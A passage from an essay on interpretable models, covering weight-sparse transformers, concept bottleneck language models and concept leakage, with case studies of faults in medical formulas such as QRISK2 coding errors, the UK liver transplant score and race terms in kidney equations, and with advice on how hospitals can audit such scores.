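Developers have recently tried to make language models readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on computer code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. Each part of these models connects to only a few others, so a researcher can trace the connections behind a particular behaviour.

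Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by counting the connections a model needs for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. The sparse model needed about one-sixteenth as many as an ordinary model with the same overall performance. The researchers concede that this count, which measures structure, does not fully capture what people mean by interpretability.

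The team also read three of these circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and found a fault in one. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists. Like the asthma rule, the fault was found because people could read the model. But these readers were the model's developers, they picked circuits that looked simple, and they were not checking individual answers for a user. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best models.

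A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually. This is also evidence about the model's structure.

Other teams have added a concept bottleneck to a language model. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024), a model that classifies restaurant reviews first scores each text on features such as "overpriced". Online workers rated how well each feature's name matched the texts that activated it most, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for an earlier method. Workers also compared explanations, preferring the new model's in half of the comparisons and the older method's in 29 per cent. They did not look for wrong classifications in either task.

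The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in June 2026 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Its scores on standard tests are within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. According to Classmethod's technical blog post *Can You See What's Inside?*, the model has 33,732 named features and 101,196 unnamed ones, so three-quarters of its features have no label for a user to read.

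Guide Labs tested whether the names make sense. Nine people saw lists of words associated with 100 of the features and judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of their responses. For 34 features, people then rated how well different names fitted the words, giving automatically generated names an average of 4.0 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.5. This is useful groundwork, since people need meaningful names to check the features. But neither Guide Labs, Sun and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues measured whether people catch more wrong answers with these models than with an ordinary model.

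Some evaluations are also relying less on people. *CBX-Bench* (2026) uses a panel of AI models to judge the explanations of concept bottleneck models. The panel can compare many explanations cheaply, but its ratings can't replace testing whether a doctor notices a mistake.

### Wrong features and hidden information

In all these designs, people can read the last step but not the network that supplies its inputs. If the network wrongly reports B and C from a scan, the sum 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 is still correct, so the doctor can find the error only by comparing each feature with the scan. The skin model of Furby and colleagues detected features with 91 per cent accuracy, or about two mistakes per image across 22 features.

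A feature may also represent something other than what its name suggests. In the public bird dataset that Bogani and colleagues used, the labels describe the species, not the individual photograph. A sparrow photographed from behind can carry the label "striped chest" although its chest isn't visible. A network trained on such labels may learn to recognise the species first and then report the chest that goes with it, in which case the feature would give users no independent reason to believe the prediction. For their experiment, Bogani and colleagues picked photographs in which every feature was visible and verified the labels by hand, but users of a deployed model would also encounter photographs in which some features are hidden.

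Information hidden in the exact values is harder to spot. Suppose the network gives A, B and C the values 0.48, 0.60 and 0.48, and the screen marks a feature as present above 0.5. The doctor sees only B marked as present, which is worth 1 point, and expects the model not to recommend calling a specialist. But if the model adds up the exact values, the total is 2 × 0.48 + 0.60 + 0.48 = 2.04, and it recommends the call.

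The decimals may reflect uncertainty about each feature, but if a developer trains both steps together to make the final prediction as accurate as possible, they can also encode any other information that improves it. For example, all three values might rise slightly for scans from a portable machine, because hospitals use those for patients too ill to move. The model would then be using the type of machine, which is not on its list of features. Researchers call this concept leakage. Training the two steps separately, as Bogani and colleagues did, removes the incentive for leakage but doesn't guarantee that each value measures the feature it is named after.

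Information can also bypass the named features. Sun and colleagues added an unnamed channel to their text-writing model because a few named features cannot capture everything a language model needs to write a sentence. They then tested whether the named features controlled the output, for instance by turning "sport" up to see whether the model wrote about sport. On news topics, this worked 52 per cent of the time in an ordinary version and 85 per cent after extra training that removed topic information from the unnamed channel. On a dataset with 14 topics, the figures were 21 and 76 per cent. Both versions identified the topic of a text equally well, with at least 94 per cent accuracy, so a user of the ordinary version would have seen the right topic on the screen and wrongly assumed that it controlled the text.

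A hospital can test for these problems before relying on staff to catch them. It can have doctors label the features in a few hundred of its own scans and compare their labels with the network's. It can also round every feature to 0 or 1 and see how many recommendations change. If many do, the features on the screen do not fully account for the model's advice. Even without these problems, a bottleneck helps most when users can verify a feature more easily than the prediction. For example, someone who can't identify a sparrow can still see whether its chest is striped.

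## Finding faults in a formula already in use

Some faults reach patients because inspectors miss them, and others arise later, when somebody connects a sound model to new software. Three medical formulas show who finds such faults and how long it takes. All three are regressions with weights that experts can read, and each gave wrong or disputed results for at least four years before anyone corrected them.

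### A sound formula with wrong inputs

Most British GPs say they use the QRISK score. One version, QRISK2, estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The formula is public, and anyone can use it online. Many GPs instead used a copy inside SystmOne, the company TPP's record system, which could fill in the calculator from the patient's notes.

The notes store each diagnosis as a code. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the copy lacked some codes, and the table that matched QRISK2's codes to the different set in SystmOne contained errors. If a doctor had recorded an irregular heartbeat under a code that the calculator didn't recognise, the calculator would leave that box empty and give the risk for someone with a regular heartbeat. The score would be too low, even though the weights and arithmetic were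 correct.

In a letter from NHS England to GPs, Geddes (2016, *In full*) explained that scores since 2009 might be wrong. The error arose when the calculator took its entries from the patient's record, or when a practice used the scores to search for patients. Clinicians who cleared the form and entered the data themselves got the correct score, as did users of the online version. An expert who studied the published formula would therefore have found nothing wrong.

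A GP could have caught the error by comparing the completed form with the patient's notes, but automatic filling is meant to save busy doctors from doing that. GPs who have QRISK in their software report using it far more often than other GPs. Automatic filling probably encouraged them to use the score, but it also removed the step in which a person read each fact before entering it.

TPP identified the problem in April 2016, about seven years after it began. NHS England did not explain how in its letter. TPP estimated that the errors had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Most of the scores were only slightly wrong, and the regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients low. But a small error can change a patient's treatment if the score is near a threshold. National guidance recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people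 with a risk above 10 per cent if changes in lifestyle had not worked. A patient given a score of 9 per cent instead of 11 could therefore miss out on a useful drug.

Fixing the calculator took two months, and dealing with the effects of its error took longer. The corrected software used each patient's current data, so a new score could differ from the old one because of the coding error, ageing, new diagnoses or treatment. Someone who had started statins after a score of 12 per cent might now score 8 per cent because the drug had worked, or because the first score had been too high. Two of NHS England's clinical directors, whose advice accompanied the letter, suggested telling such patients that nobody knew what their untreated score would be, and letting them choose whether to try stopping the statins.

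NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected patient they reviewed. Practices had until 31 October 2017, 18 months after TPP found the error, to start any treatment these patients needed.

### Recomputing scores from the original records

A hospital can look for this kind of fault by recomputing a sample of scores. Someone who has not seen the stored score reads the patient's original notes, types the facts into an independent copy of the calculator, and then compares the new score with the stored one. The copy must not draw on the same automatic query, or it will repeat the same mistake.

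If a share p of all scores is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n patients contains at least one wrong score is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of scores are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong score. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the sample must contain about 300 scores to have the same chance.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find coding errors, however, because a missing code affects every patient who has it. Testers can choose one patient for each code that should count towards the score, including the rare codes, and check whether the calculator ticks the right box. They can also invent test patients with known answers and run them through the calculator again after every software update.

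A fault in the national scheme that allocates livers for transplant shows the need for repeated tests. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes also introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, this change altered how many patients appeared on the lists for individual livers. The agency removed it after eight days. A change in the length of a list is probably easier to notice than a slightly wrong percentage in one patient's notes.

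Recomputation finds differences between the intended formula and the working software. If the formula itself is wrong, the recomputation and the software will give the same wrong answer.

### A liver score in which cancer lengthened life

NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018. It ranks most adults on the national waiting list whenever a liver becomes available from a donor whom doctors have declared brain-dead. Before that, the service had offered livers by region and then by how urgently patients needed them. The new score is a difference between two predictions:

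score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The scheme's designers call a patient's predicted survival with a transplant "utility" and predicted survival without one "need". The score is utility minus need. A patient predicted to live 1,600 days with the liver and 400 without it scores 1,200. Another patient predicted to live 1,600 days with it and 900 without it scores 700, so the first patient gets the offer. If two patients have the same utility, the one predicted to live longer without a transplant gets the lower score.

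In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia, Rowe and other transplant specialists tested the score on simulated patients with chronic liver disease. Adding a small liver cancer roughly doubled a patient's predicted survival without a transplant (relative effect 2.08), and adding a large one also increased it (relative effect 1.49). A patient who developed cancer therefore became less likely to receive an offer.

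In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they died or became too ill. That ratio does not prove the survival prediction was wrong, since people who receive few offers have longer to deteriorate. The simulation is stronger evidence of a fault because it changed only the cancer.

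### Why the weights looked reasonable

The developers had fitted separate regressions to patients with and without cancer, so neither regression had a weight for cancer itself. A simplified, invented version shows how this can hide a fault. Suppose the models for survival without a transplant were

no cancer: days = 900 − 20 × severity of liver disease

cancer: days = 1,300 − 20 × severity of liver disease − 30 × tumour size in centimetres

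The first model predicts that a patient with a liver disease severity of 20 and no cancer will live 500 days, but the second predicts 840 days for a patient with the same severity and a two-centimetre tumour. The fault is in the models' constants, 900 and 1,300, which come from different groups of patients. An inspector would find every weight sensible, because worse liver disease shortens predicted survival in both models and a larger tumour shortens it in the second.

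In this example a reader could still compare the two constants. In the real models, each constant is a whole survival curve for a chosen reference patient, so nobody could see the effect of cancer from the weights alone. The reference for patients without cancer was a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who had joined the list in 2006. A technical paper by NHS Blood and Transplant reported that the position of these curves depended on the year of registration chosen as the reference, and that the pattern was inconsistent within and between the two groups.

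Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the patients with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. They compare the result with the pneumonia model's finding about asthma. In that model, inspectors could see a single weight with the wrong sign, but the liver score's fault appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both regressions.

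This kind of simulation takes little computing time. A team can take 1,000 realistic patients and change one factor at a time, which means 28,000 recalculations for a score with 28 factors. Doctors should write down beforehand which way they expect each change to move the result, as inspectors should when they edit a model. The team must also avoid impossible patients, such as someone with a tumour size but no tumour. A surprising result doesn't prove there is an error, but the team should investigate it.

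### The defence of the score

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the scheme in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. They replied, according to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns.

Stable livers could explain why patients with cancer survived longer in the old data, since doctors may have put them on the list because of a tumour, before their livers began to fail. But this difference between groups gives no reason to think that a particular patient will live longer after developing cancer. The risk that cancer returns is a reason to predict shorter survival with a transplant (the first part of the score), but not longer survival without one.

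The defenders also pointed to fewer deaths on the waiting list, and their evidence for this is better. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. Patients also survived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Allen and colleagues helped to build the scheme, but the improvement is too large to attribute to chance.

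The score may not explain all of the improvement. The country moved from regional to national sharing of livers at the same time, which could have saved lives under almost any reasonable ranking. The improvement also looks less certain in later data. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of new patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. For the years since, NHS Blood and Transplant reports figures from 6 to 12 per cent. Those years include the pandemic, when transplant centres closed or suspended patients, so the figures don't show that the score stopped working. In any case, a score can reduce total deaths and still rank one group of patients wrongly.

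### A warning about the five-year limit

The other main criticism is that the score counts only the next five years of life, because the developers had little data on longer survival. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2 years without a transplant and 32 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 13 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 30 more years and the older one 12. But the score counts only 3 of the younger patient's extra years and 4 of the older patient's, so the older patient ranks higher.

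The table shows median predictions for patients modelled on those at Scotland's transplant unit. The two groups' liver disease was equally severe by the usual British measure.

| Prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The score predicts that both groups will live through most of the five years (1,826 days) after a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the utility part of the score therefore hardly distinguishes between patients, and the ranking depends mainly on how soon each would die without a transplant. The designers had wanted the score to take account of survival after a transplant, which was one of its main advantages over ranking by need.

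A patient group foresaw the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues quote its response to an official consultation: "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group could work this out without the weights, because it needed to know only what the score would predict and over what period.

The warning had no visible effect. In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had discovered by accident that the score would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and health officials told her she wouldn't understand it. She learned how it affected younger people from an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison, who had published the cancer simulations with Attia and others that March. By entering different patients, she could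 see how the score changed without following the regressions.

People can reasonably disagree on the moral question of whether a health service should give more weight to the decades a young patient might gain. Here the available data settled it by default. Narayanan and colleagues add that public descriptions of the score listed its inputs prominently, although the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness. Anyone checking a score should therefore ask which outcome it predicts, over what period, and whether that matches the purpose of the decision.

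### What has changed in the liver scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant was re-examining the regressions before the cancer simulations were published. Taylor (2020), one of its statisticians, planned simulations of the effect of new estimates and noted that the developers had originally chosen factors for their clinical relevance alone. The agency began using new estimates on 4 October 2022, five months before Attia and colleagues published their letter. In May 2023 it also set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, after its monitoring committee discussed that factor.

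In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups still asked whether the new estimates had helped people with cancer. They also asked for a clear, peer-reviewed explanation of the calculation, a review of how it weights age, and some allowance for quality of life.

A formal review of the scheme proposed larger changes in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, shows that the review favoured a simpler score based on need that did not use age unadjusted. The review also recommended an appeals process and a calculator for patients and doctors. A drawback of ranking by need is that the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant, as the British Liver Trust explains.

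The score remained in use throughout. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), in effect since 3 October 2025, still ranks patients by it. The score now uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. These include age. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. Rowe appears to be the specialist who co-wrote the cancer letter.

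### A disputed factor that everyone could see

The race term in kidney equations was always visible. In 1999 Andrew Levey and colleagues published an equation that estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood, mainly from the level of creatinine, a waste product. If the patient was Black, it multiplied the estimate by 1.18. A widely used successor from 2009 used 1.159. In the developers' data, Black participants had better kidney function on average than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. Researchers commonly attributed this to greater muscle mass, though there was little evidence for that explanation.

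The multiplier could delay treatment for Black patients. In the United States, adults can begin to earn waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated filtration rate falls to 20. Suppose the 2009 equation gives a patient 18 before any adjustment for race. A white patient with that result qualifies, but for a Black patient the estimate becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is too high to qualify.

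Published evidence against the multiplier dates from at least 2008, when researchers in South Africa found that the 1999 equation's shorter successor worked better for Black South Africans without it. In the United States, the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts criticised the practice in a 2015 talk, and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston stopped using the multiplier in 2017. Medical students and doctors campaigned for other hospitals to do the same. Their campaign grew in 2020, amid national protests about racism, and two American kidney organisations set up a task force. In September 2021 the task force recommended a new equation without race.

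The new equation also has errors. In the data that Lesley Inker and colleagues used to test it, the 2009 version overestimated Black patients' filtration rate by a median of 3.7 units. Deleting the multiplier alone would have underestimated it by 7.1. The new equation underestimates it by 3.6 and overestimates everyone else's by 3.9. The main argument for removing the multiplier was that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for anything in the body, so doctors should not use it to decide who is ill.

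Anyone reading the formula could already see that changing only the patient's race raises the result by 16 per cent. Simulation would have shown the same thing at once. The dispute lasted because people disagreed about whether the race multiplier was justified, and simulation cannot settle that because it shows only what a factor does.

### Checking a model without reading it

Reading the weights played a limited part in these discoveries. It made the race term obvious, but the QRISK2 error wasn't in the formula, and running the liver score revealed the cancer problem. Access to a working copy of the model and to the original records helped most. Anyone can build a working copy from a published formula, but a company could also let auditors test a black box by submitting test patients to it.

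Researchers have found serious faults in black boxes by examining their outputs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that selected American patients for extra care. They compared its scores with patients' health and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. As with the liver score, the fault was in the choice of what to predict.

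A readable model can still make the cause of a fault easier to find. After the simulations showed that cancer raised predicted survival, auditors could see a possible explanation in the separate regressions and a place to make the repair. They might have found the same pattern in a black box but had more trouble tracing its cause.

As with the asthma case, we can't calculate a detection rate from these famous discoveries, because nobody can count the errors that remain undiscovered. To measure the rate, a hospital would again have to plant errors, this time in a test copy of the system it already uses.

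### Giving someone the power to act

In two of these disputes, people knew about the problem long before anyone changed the formula.

| Problem | In use from | Earliest known warning | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 codes | 2009 | April 2016, from the supplier | June 2016 |
| Cancer in the liver score | March 2018 | Monitoring data from the first three years | October 2022 |
| Five-year limit in the liver score | March 2018 | 2015, from a patient group | Score still in use in October 2025 |
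| Race in kidney equations | 1999 | 2008 or earlier, from researchers | 2021 |

TPP could act quickly because it controlled the software and the error was undisputed. It asked GPs to stop using the calculator while it investigated. The liver scheme had a monitoring committee, but PSC Support complains that some changes had still not been made more than five years after the responsible groups agreed on them. The charity wants computer systems that staff can adjust more easily. Doctors treating an individual patient could not override the score, and Meredith had no way to appeal.

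A hospital should therefore name a person who can suspend a score, and decide in advance what staff will use in its place. That person should have to answer every reported fault by a fixed date, including faults reported by patients. Some reports, such as those about age and race, will concern values, and a statistician should not settle these alone. The hospital should also store the inputs and the software version with every score, so that if someone finds a fault years later, staff can work out what the score should have been on the day. Such records would have spared the QRISK2 patients much of the uncertainty about whether they had ever needed statins.
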